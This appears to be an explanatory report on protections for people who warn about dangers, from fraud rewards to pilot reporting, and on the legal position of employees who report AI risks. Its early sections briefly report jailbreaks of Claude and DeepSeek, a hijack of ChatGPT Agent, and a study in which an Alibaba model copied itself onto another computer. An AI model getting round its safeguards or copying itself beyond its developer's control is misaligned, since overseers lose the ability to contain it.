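Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the end of 2023. The institutes jointly published a test of Anthropic's latest Claude model in November 2024 and another of an OpenAI model in December. The American institute reported that testers could usually get around the Claude model's safeguards with known tricks.

Both governments changed the institutes' names and instructions in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, and ministers said it would focus on serious dangers such as weapons and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In March, *WIRED* reported that the American institute had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with outside researchers and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation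 (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the change and complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. In July the White House told CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda.

The British institute's new name evidently did not stop it from discussing safety or publishing bad news. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which drew on tests of more than 30 models, said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. The report also covered the danger of people losing control of AI, which the government's announcement had hardly stressed.

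CAISI's output changed more. Its most prominent publication of 2025 was a September evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. There is no particular reason to doubt those figures, but the institute's change in emphasis may still distort the public's view of AI risk. In 2024 it published full reports on the weaknesses of American models, while in 2025 its best-known report compared them favourably with a foreign rival.

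CAISI did examine American products, though. The same month, it described how its staff had found a way to hijack OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had then fixed. It also kept testing American models before release, but left the companies to publish most of the results. Outsiders can't tell from this whether CAISI found less to worry about, preferred to work quietly or expected trouble from its superiors. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, an April 2026 Transformer newsletter, criticized the state of such testing in its title and noted that CAISI was reportedly about to get a new director, Chris Fall.

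### Researchers in China

Some prominent Chinese scientists warn about AI in much the same terms as their Western colleagues. In July 2025, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton and others in Shanghai in a statement warning that AI systems might escape human control. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that an Alibaba model had copied itself onto a computer in 90% of trials, and called for international action. According to Reuters, Chen Deli, a researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in November 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but expected its effect on society to be negative.

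Evaluators and researchers in China work under rules that restrict some kinds of warning. Since 2023, companies offering AI services to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that undermines the state. A 2021 regulation on software flaws requires companies to report them to the government within two days. It generally bars people from publishing a flaw before there is a fix, or from giving the details to foreigners other than the product's maker. It also forbids deliberately exaggerating the danger. Preventing attacks is a sensible reason for some of these restrictions, but a researcher can't know in advance what an official will consider exaggerated, and may say less to be safe. It is unclear whether the regulation covers tricks that defeat an AI model's safeguards.

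Informal pressure is even harder to see. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told the country's leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, for fear they might reveal secrets. That could also reduce how often they talk privately with foreign colleagues about AI risk.

Public warnings in China about losing control of AI show that the government tolerates them. It also has reasons to welcome them, since its own official guidance lists the same danger and it wants other countries to see it as a responsible power. The warnings are therefore little evidence of whether a Chinese researcher could criticise the police's use of facial recognition or report that a state-backed company had hidden an accident. Few researchers do so publicly, but the others might be silent because they are afraid, approve of what is happening,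 or know nothing about it. Researchers who have moved abroad can speak more freely, but they may have been unhappier than those who stayed, and many still have family in China.

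## Which protections helped in the earlier cases?

Some of the protections tried by governments and courts support people who speak out, for example by paying them for information or forbidding press officers to rewrite their findings. These protections help only if someone takes the risk of relying on them. Others, such as court orders that make a company open its files, release information even if nobody inside is willing to speak, but the information may come out long after the harm.

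### Paying people who expose fraud

Under the US False Claims Act, someone who knows that a company has cheated the government can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. This can persuade even a selfish employee to speak up. Suppose speaking up would cost the employee $60,000 on average but would have a 5% chance of recovering $20 million for the government. A 15% share would then be worth $150,000 on average.

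In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004. They searched roughly 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each one. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board. Employees exposed 17% of these, auditors exposed 10%, and 7% were exposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator.

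Rewards for exposing fraud are most often available in healthcare, because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds and 14% of the others. The difference remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for how heavily each industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had.

However, those percentages come from a small sample, about 9 of 22 healthcare cases and 18 of 130 others. If journalists had uncovered three of the nine first, the healthcare figure would have been 27%.

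The comparison also can't show that rewards lead to more frauds being exposed. Suppose employees expose 7 frauds and outsiders expose 43, so the employees' share is 14%. If a reward prompts employees to expose 13 of the frauds that journalists would otherwise have exposed, the employees' share rises to 40%, but the total is still 50. The public would probably learn of some of those frauds sooner, though.

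Employees had good reason to want a large reward. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The three rewards that courts had settled by the time of the study were worth $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but the employees had waited five to ten years for them.

Legal protection against dismissal seemed to achieve less. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made it illegal for listed companies to fire employees for reporting fraud, and required them to set up confidential channels for complaints about accounting. Afterwards the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%. The study included only 27 employee cases, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. But Dyck and colleagues give plausible reasons to doubt there was one. A protected employee can still be shunned and passed over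 for promotion, and will lose the job anyway if the fraud bankrupts the company.

### Do rewards invite false reports?

If informants can win millions, some people will presumably make things up. Dyck and colleagues tested this by comparing the share of shareholder lawsuits that were frivolous in healthcare and in other industries. They counted a lawsuit as frivolous if a judge dismissed it or the company settled for less than $3 million. The share was lower in healthcare.

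This figure is reassuring but indirect, because it measures shareholder lawsuits, not claims by employees seeking a reward. Employees could have filed many worthless claims without affecting it.

A later reward programme, run by the SEC, limits the harm from false reports. The SEC pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, but only if their tips lead to a successful case. In the 2024 financial year it received nearly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and gave awards to 47 people. The two people wasted some of the officials' time, but their bad tips earned them nothing. The SEC also checks tips privately, so a false one does less damage to an innocent company than a false public accusation would.

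Rewarding people for warning of a danger would be harder than rewarding them for reporting fraud. A fraud informant can take a share of the money recovered, but an engineer who prevents an explosion recovers no money, and nobody can be sure that the explosion would have happened. A government could pay a fixed sum for evidence that a company broke a safety rule, but that wouldn't help with dangers that no rule covers.

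### Scientific-integrity policies in the United States

After James Hansen's complaint, NASA's new media rules allowed its scientists to discuss their work with reporters, as long as they made clear when they were giving personal views. In 2010 the White House told federal science agencies to write scientific integrity policies and said press officers must never ask scientists to alter their findings. More than twenty agencies eventually adopted them.

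Outside scrutiny sped up some of the changes. According to Eos' *The government sidelines science but to what extent*, the National Science Foundation developed a media policy in 2011 after a campaign group surveyed federal scientists and analysed agencies' rules. In 2013 the US Geological Survey improved its social media policy within hours of the release of an assessment covering several agencies. But the Canadian information commissioner found that an agency can improve its written rules without its scientists becoming any freer.

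A better test came in September 2019, when President Trump wrote on Twitter that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit Alabama. About twenty minutes later, government forecasters in Birmingham, Alabama, told residents that they were not in danger. Five days later, the forecasters' parent agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issued an unsigned statement criticising them.

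The public got the correct forecast in time because NOAA's Birmingham office could publish it without asking headquarters. The agency's integrity policy led to an investigation, and in June 2020, nine months after the forecast, an outside panel found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated the policy. He kept his job, and in October 2025 the Senate confirmed him as the agency's permanent head.

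President Biden's administration strengthened the policies, and in May 2025 Trump ordered each agency to undo the changes and put a political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations. In the order, Trump argued that agencies had misused science under Biden, citing official advice on reopening schools during the pandemic. That complaint may have some merit, but a political appointee is a poor choice to investigate interference by other political appointees.

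Weeks later, employees of the Environmental Protection Agency published a letter accusing its leaders of ignoring science. The agency suspended 139 of the signers and later dismissed several. It said they had undermined the administration's agenda. The signers had attacked policy as well as defending science, so an integrity policy might not have covered the whole letter. But the National Institutes of Health, whose staff had published a similar letter that June, did not respond with mass suspensions. Both agencies answered to the same president, so the difference probably depended on who ran each agency.

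In February 2026 the administration also finalised a rule that makes it easier to dismiss tens of thousands of civil servants in jobs that influence policy. A scientist in such a job may have the right to speak under an integrity policy and still decide that the risk of dismissal is too great.

These policies helped somewhat under leaders who wanted to follow them, because the policies specified what press officers should not do. They protected much less against leaders who wanted to interfere, because those leaders could rewrite the policies or decline to punish anyone who broke them.

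### Canada's contractual right to speak

Canadian federal scientists tried to protect their right to speak by putting it into their collective agreement. The government elected in 2015 had already told them they could talk to the media, but a later government could have reversed that. Their union therefore negotiated a clause that lets members speak about their science and research without being official spokespeople. Research Money's *Federal researchers gain scientific integrity clause in new collective agreement* reports that departments also promised to develop integrity policies. A scientist who is punished for speaking can file a grievance and, if necessary, take it to an independent adjudicator.

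The union repeated its 2013 survey in the middle of 2017. About 3,000 scientists replied, roughly a quarter fewer than four years earlier.

| What the scientists reported | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| They could not speak freely to the media about their work | 90% | 53% |
| They could not share concerns about a harmful decision without fear of censure or retaliation | 86% | 73% |

The first figure fell by 37 percentage points and the second by only 13. Scientists were evidently quicker to notice that the rules had changed than to believe that nobody would punish them. Speaking to a reporter about fish research is also much safer than accusing one's own department of endangering the public, and the new clause mainly covered that kind of interview.

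The fall in the first figure is far too large to be random error, but different kinds of scientists may have answered the two surveys. Scientists were angry about the media rules in 2013, and if some of the angriest stopped replying once the rules had gone, the figures would have improved even if nobody's working life got better. The real improvement would be larger than the table shows if it was mainly contented scientists who stopped replying.

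Repeating some of the 2013 questions unchanged would give misleading results. PIPSC had asked whether managers or press staff had stopped scientists from answering a question "in the past 5 years". In mid-2017, that period would have included more than three years of the old government, so a scientist could have answered "yes" about something that no longer happened.

The change of government is more likely than the contract clause to have caused most of the improvement. The new government had lifted the restrictions more than a year before the survey, while the clause had been in force for a few months at most. Even a perfect comparison couldn't show that the clause was responsible.

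The clause is meant to protect scientists from a government that wants to silence them, but no such government has tested it, because the same party has been in power since 2015. A later contract, Treasury Board of Canada's *Applied Science and Patent Examination (SP)*, still includes the memorandum on integrity. According to PIPSC's *Applied Science and Patent Examination Group*, the group's agreement expired on September 30, 2026, and the two sides were negotiating a new one that autumn. An expired agreement generally stays in force during such talks. A hostile government could try to bargain the clause away, but it would have to do so openly and might have to offer something in return.

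### Opening the tobacco companies' files

The tobacco companies' secrets first came out through a leak. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, copied thousands of pages of the company's papers, and *The New York Times* began reporting on them in May 1994. They included the 1963 memo on nicotine by the company's lawyer, which contradicted what the industry's leaders had told Congress a month earlier.

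Leaks show only what one person managed to copy, but lawsuits can uncover far more. Minnesota sued the tobacco industry in 1994, and its lawyers used the court's powers to obtain more than 30 million pages of company documents. Such documents usually go back into storage when a lawsuit ends, but Minnesota's 1998 settlement required the companies to open them to the public. A settlement with 46 other states later that year required the companies to put documents online.

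The tobacco companies' internal documents were very strong evidence of what the companies knew, because they had written the documents themselves and couldn't dismiss them as a critic's invention. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, relied heavily on the documents when she ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades. She ordered them to publish corrections. The companies appealed over the wording for so long that the corrections didn't run in newspapers until November 2017.

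The number of lives the documents saved is much harder to estimate. Americans smoked less after 1998, but the settlements also pushed up the price of cigarettes, and cities were banning smoking in restaurants and offices. The public did not read the nicotine memo until 31 years after its author wrote it, by which time smoking was killing about 400,000 Americans a year.

Companies can also make this kind of release fail by withholding damaging papers. Tobacco companies sent some of their scientific research through their lawyers so that they could claim legal privilege over it. In the Minnesota case, the courts ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 documents that they had claimed were privileged.

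### Does openness make people write less?

If employees expect strangers to read their memos, they may stop writing down their doubts. This could make a company more dangerous. If an engineer is afraid to record a concern about a valve, for example, the next engineer won't know about it. There is some evidence that fear of disclosure changes what people record or keep. Some Canadian managers avoided putting instructions in emails that the public could request. In 2002 an Australian judge found that a tobacco company had destroyed documents to keep them from people who might sue it, although an appeal court overturned that ruling.

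In these examples, though, people were mostly hiding instructions and evidence that could embarrass them. A record of an engineer's doubts about a valve usually helps the engineer in court but hurts the manager who ignored them, so the manager has the stronger reason to want nothing in writing.

Lawmakers can limit the damage by requiring companies to publish specific facts rather than everything. If a company must test a valve, record the result and publish it, its engineers can still argue freely in private about what the result means. Drug regulation works partly this way.

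### Registering trials before the results are known

Betty Dong's study could stay hidden for years because few outsiders had any reason to look for it. A public register of trials makes hidden studies easier to notice. Before a trial begins, the researchers record which treatment they are testing and which result (the primary outcome) will decide whether it worked. If the results never appear, or the published paper emphasises a different result, anyone can see the discrepancy.

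The United States opened its trial register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

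Their explanation is that researchers used to measure many outcomes and then report whichever had improved. Someone who tests twenty unrelated outcomes of a useless treatment has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect at the usual 5% threshold (1 − 0.95²⁰). Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the registered one. If the two successful trials were not among those twelve, researchers following the old practice could have claimed success in 14 of the 25 (56%), almost exactly the share before 2000.

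But every trial published from 2000 onwards was registered before publication and none of the earlier ones was, so the figures can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around then. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some other explanations. Placebo use hardly changed (60% of trials before, 64% after), so the change in results wasn't simply due to newer drugs being compared with other treatments more often. Company sponsorship is also an unlikely cause, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some and companies would prefer good results.

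Other explanations are possible. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become directly involved in running most of the trials.

The later trials also relied less on intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which are easier to improve than a patient's chance of dying. About half of the earlier trials judged success by such a measure, but only about four of the later ones did. This doesn't explain the fall, because among trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks and strokes, roughly 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

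Comparing trials of the same treatment is a fairer test. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) made this comparison using trials that other researchers had already grouped by treatment. Trials not registered in advance reported larger benefits, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.81. At that ratio, if a drug's registered trials showed a 20% cut in the odds of a bad outcome, its other trials would show a cut of about 35%. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, which narrowly includes 1, the value for no difference.

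Other evidence points the same way but is equally uncertain. *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* found positive results in 67% of trials registered in advance and 73% of the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that only 33 of 120 very large trials showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. A low success rate is therefore fairly normal for large trials, and the 57% before 2000 may need the most explaining. Registration probably does reduce exaggeration, but by much less than the fall from 57% to 8% suggests.

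Trial registration works less well against unreported results. US law requires many trials to post their results within a year of finishing, but FDA (2026) reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by this requirement had posted none. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* gives the possible fine as $14,724 per study per day, or about $5.4 million for a year's delay, but the reminders asked for voluntary compliance. The requirement also doesn't apply to most of the studies on the register, including the earliest trials of new drugs, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

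### A food agency that can publish its own advice

During the BSE crisis, the British ministry responsible for food safety was also responsible for farming. In April 2000 the government moved food safety to a new body, the Food Standards Agency. By law, its main objective is to protect people's health from risks in food, and its functions include giving the public advice and information. It can publish the advice it gives to ministers, so they can't easily claim the advice was more reassuring than it was. It also holds its board meetings in public.

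The agency soon faced a question much like the one about beef. Scientists thought that BSE might have infected sheep, though nobody had found it in a flock. The agency told the public this and said it was not advising people to stop eating lamb. Earlier officials had feared that such a statement would cause a panic, but lamb sales did not collapse the way beef sales had. The episode shows that officials can admit uncertainty about food without causing a panic, though one case doesn't prove that the public will always stay calm.

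The best evidence that publication changed behaviour comes from the agency's tests for campylobacter, a bacterium common in raw poultry and the leading cause of bacterial food poisoning in Britain. The agency began testing chickens from shops in 2014, and that November it published a figure for each supermarket by name. About 19% of the chickens in the first year's survey had the highest level of contamination. By late 2016 the share had fallen to about 7%.

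Supermarkets disliked appearing at the bottom of a public list, but contamination may have fallen for other reasons, since the industry had already agreed to reduce it. The numbers are also not perfectly comparable, because some processors had started cutting off the neck skin, which is the dirtiest part of the bird and the part the agency tested. Removing it improved the survey results, but it also made the chickens safer to eat.

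The same episode shows how a power to publish can fall short. The law allowed the agency to publish the supermarkets' names but set no deadline for doing so. When the agency released its first quarterly results in August 2014, it left out the names, explaining that it had too few samples to compare the supermarkets fairly. Critics suspected that retailers had pressured it.

Ministers also kept some control over the agency, because they appoint most of its board and decide its responsibilities. In 2010 they took nutrition policy in England away from it. A food agency also can't publish findings about problems it hasn't looked for. In 2013 Ireland's food authority, rather than the UK agency, discovered horse meat in beefburgers on sale in Ireland and the UK.

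### Confidential reports from pilots

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its pilots. According to AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, United also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which "didn't know what to do with the information".

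In May 1975 the FAA set up a programme to collect incident reports. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes how the FAA offered not to discipline most people who reported an incident promptly, with exceptions for crimes, accidents and reckless behaviour. AOPA says the programme had received no reports after six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency that punishes pilots could not also receive their confessions.

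The FAA then paid NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and Billings, a NASA researcher, counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter. The FAA had promised leniency under both systems, so the change of recipient is the most likely reason for the difference. NASA also designed its system more carefully, which may have helped.

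A pilot reports to NASA on a form with a detachable strip that carries the pilot's name. Two analysts read each report within five working days and may phone the pilot with questions. They then return the strip as proof that the pilot reported, remove anything from the report that could identify the pilot, and destroy the original. Anyone can search anonymous versions of selected reports online. NASA says the system has never revealed who filed a report.

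The pilot also gets limited immunity. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives the conditions under which the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend a licence:

- the violation was accidental and did not involve a crime, a crash or incompetence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it

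The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule. A pilot who flies drunk gains nothing by reporting it, and a careless pilot can't use the immunity repeatedly.

By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent over 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a problem, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is roughly one alert for every 280 reports. The reports also contributed to a 1981 rule banning unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but engines, radar and training have also improved, which makes the system's contribution hard to isolate.

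NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert. In the first quarter, 108 of the 130 alerts got a response, and in 70 of those cases someone was taking action. That is a good record for a new system, but nearly half of the alerts had not yet led to any known action.

On January 29, 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. FlightGlobal reported that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, found 15,214 occasions, or about 13 a day, between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport. The data came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration could have consulted at any time.

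NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* says that the FAA did not properly analyse this information or act on it in time. Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports that the FAA had looked at incidents one by one to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and so missed the pattern. One investigator said that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that their managers often discouraged reports that "made the facility look bad". Many reports still got through, and the disaster was due more to the FAA's failure to study them than to a lack of reporting.

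### Which protections have the best evidence?

The table ranks the protections by how strongly the evidence shows that they changed what people learned about a danger.

| Protection | Strength of evidence | When it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered release of tobacco documents | Very strong | Decades after the companies knew |
| Confidential reporting in aviation | Strong for reporting, weak for accidents prevented | Before accidents, when someone acted |
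| Rewards for exposing fraud | Moderate | After the fraud had begun |
| Trial registration | Moderate | Often before doctors adopted a treatment |
| The Food Standards Agency's power to publish | Moderate for chicken, otherwise weak | While people were still at risk |
| Canada's right to speak | Weak for the contract itself | Untested by a hostile government |
| US integrity policies | Weak | Mostly under leaders who supported them |
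| Job protection for fraud whistleblowers | No visible benefit | Unclear |

The tobacco documents rank first because their effect is clear without statistics. Without the lawsuits, most of the papers would still be in the companies' files. Aviation reporting ranks second because the FAA's failed programme provides an unusually good comparison. The parliamentary immunity that kept Argentina's private inflation estimates in public view would rank somewhere near the food agency.

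A highly ranked protection isn't necessarily the most useful. People who had smoked for thirty years gained little from learning in 1994 what Brown & Williamson's lawyer had known in 1963. By contrast, a confidential report about a misleading instruction can save the next crew given the same instruction. But a crash that doesn't happen leaves no evidence, so protections that work early will usually look weaker in studies than those that expose a scandal afterwards.

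## What protects people who report AI risks today?

Employees who test an AI model are usually the first to know if it is dangerous. Their legal protection for warning others depends mostly on where they work.

Suppose an evaluation engineer finds that her company's new model can guide an amateur through making a deadly virus. Her managers plan to release it in three days with safeguards she thinks are easy to get around. As far as she knows, the release wouldn't break any law.

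### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developers of the largest models to punish a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic risk. A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

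- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping its developer's or user's control

The engineer almost certainly qualifies, since testing models is her job and a deadly virus could easily harm more than 50 people. She may tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. SB 53 would not protect her if she called a journalist, even with the release an hour away, because that list does not include the public, although Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes the law as protecting employees who "warn the public".

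SB 53 might not protect an employee who reports a fear that criminals would use her company's model to shut down hospitals. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, concludes that the law does not cover this danger, however many people might die, because people would be directing the attack. LawAI also points out that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the law's threshold.

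California's general whistleblower law protects all employees, whatever their job, when they report a violation to the government or a manager. SB 53 also created new violations for them to report. It bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. If a company announced that its tests had found nothing worrying, a programmer who had seen worrying results could report the announcement to the Attorney General.

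If the company fired the engineer, she would have to show that her report was probably a contributing factor. The company would then have to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. She could also ask a judge to block the punishment while the case continued, and the judge would have to consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. These are strong rights, but the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes, so the employee's lawsuit is a bigger threat to it than the fine.

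Protecting the job of an employee who reports a risky release would not stop the release. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

### New York

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, originally had a section protecting employees and contractors who reported safety concerns. Legislators removed it in amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

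New York's general whistleblower law offsets some of this loss because it is broader than California's AI law in several ways. The law, published by the New York State Senate as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, protects anyone who reports what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no minimum number of victims. It also covers former employees and most individual contractors. The engineer could report to any public body, including a member of Congress. She would normally have to give her employer a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was serious and imminent. The law does not protect statements to the press.

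### The European Union

The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the act (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*). Koivula and Koch, who work for two nonprofits concerned with AI risk, say the extension took effect on August 2, 2026.

The European Union's directive protects a wide range of people, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. But they must be reporting a breach, which means something unlawful or contrary to the purpose of EU rules, and not just a danger. The engineer's belief that the release is lawful could therefore count against her. She should probably still ask a lawyer, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and releasing one with weak safeguards may well break that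 rule. To be protected, she would need only reasonable grounds for believing that it did. Koivula and Koch say it is unclear whether the protection covers risks from models that a company uses only internally.

Someone reporting an AI risk in the EU could go to their company, a national authority or the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission. The AI Office opened a reporting channel at the end of November 2025 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Koivula and Koch expect national authorities to offer the strongest protection, although the directive protects people who report to EU bodies equally.

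EU law also protects some statements to the press. Someone who has reported a breach can normally go public only if the authorities fail to act within three months, or six in some cases. The engineer could skip that wait if she had reasonable grounds to believe the breach was an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest". A release in three days would seem to qualify. No contract can take these rights away. If her employer punished her afterwards, a court would presume retaliation until the employer proved otherwise.

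In practice, her rights would depend on which country's law governed her job. Every member state had passed a law implementing the directive by July 2025, but Koivula and Koch report that the Commission found several of those laws inadequate.

### Britain and the DeepMind clause

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no law has been broken. An engineer with such a belief would be protected if she told her employer. She could also tell a regulator on an official list about matters within its remit, but Britain has no general AI regulator, so she might struggle to find the right one.

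Going to the press is riskier. To be protected, she would have to believe that her information was substantially true, act reasonably and not speak out for personal gain. She would have to meet a further condition, such as having already told her employer or expecting punishment if she did. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious failures, and one involving a deadly virus might qualify. But she would learn whether a tribunal agreed only after she had spoken.

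The act voids any agreement to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, so it overrides only part of Google DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism. A researcher whose managers had ignored a warning about a dangerous model could probably take the warning to a newspaper despite the ban. The act would not protect a researcher who told a newspaper that Google's leaders were greedy, though a court might refuse to enforce the ban for some other reason.

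A planned reform won't change this. Freshfields' *Beyond the Employment Rights Act* (2026) describes a new section that would void contract terms that stop workers from speaking about harassment and discrimination at work. Clifford Chance's *Restrictions on non-disclosure agreements* (2026) confirms that the section would cover non-disparagement clauses, but only on those subjects. A DeepMind employee might then be freer to speak about discrimination at work than about a dangerous AI model.

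The table sets out the engineer's position under each law.

| | California | New York | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom can she tell? | Managers, certain colleagues, the Attorney General, federal authorities | Her supervisor or any public body | Her company, a national authority, the AI Office | Her employer, or a listed regulator |
| Does the law protect her if the release is lawful? | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | Yes | Only if the release defeats the purpose of EU rules | Yes |
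| Does it cover contractors? | No | Most individuals | Yes | Some |
| Does it cover former staff? | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Generally |
| Does it cover statements to the press? | No | No | In emergencies, or if the authorities fail to act | Under strict conditions |

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so many of the people who know most about the leading models have to rely on the protections in the California column.

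### A federal bill that has not moved

A proposed federal law could protect AI employees in every American state, but there is no sign that it has moved beyond committee. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with senators from both parties. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* still listed it in the Senate's health and labour committee in June 2026. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated that August, listed only one AI bill as enacted, a law against fake and non-consensual intimate images.

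The bill would protect current and former employees who reported a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, support the bill and note that companies could not override it by contract. An employee who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. But it covers only reports to the government or inside the company, and Bullock and Arnold expect it would not protect people who report highly speculative fears.

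That would exclude many of the warnings AI researchers have given. Jacob Coxon, for example, posted his warning on X, and it was about systems that nobody has built yet. Neither the bill nor the California and New York laws would cover a statement like that.

Congress could also weaken existing protections. Cooley reports that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a federal law could remove SB 53's whistleblower section without replacing it.

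### What the companies promise

Companies can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies in July 2025, OpenAI was the only one that had published its policy in full. Employees at the other six could read their own company's rules, but outsiders could not check whether those rules were adequate.

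In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation and a route to the board. It also said that non-disparagement clauses would not stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. This goes further than SB 53, which does not protect public statements. But a company can rewrite its policies, so these promises are most useful while its leaders want to keep them.

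SB 53 now requires large developers to let covered employees report catastrophic risks anonymously, give whoever files a report monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Anonymity may offer little protection in a small team. If only five people saw a test result, a manager who reads a complaint about it knows that one of them probably made it. LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly stop companies from trying to find out who complained.

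There is little evidence about whether insiders trust these channels. The AI Whistleblower Initiative asks about this in a survey but has not published results. The "Right to Warn" letter asked for an independent body as well as company channels, so its signatories evidently did not think the companies' own channels were enough. The reasons for OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 are disputed, but whatever they were, the dismissals may have made the researchers' colleagues more hesitant to use an internal channel.

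The dismissals also reveal a gap in the law. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's contact with METR, which is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. SB 53 would have protected him if he had reported a catastrophic risk to his manager or the Attorney General, but not if he had reported it to METR, even though METR was better placed than most officials to understand it.

### What employers fear

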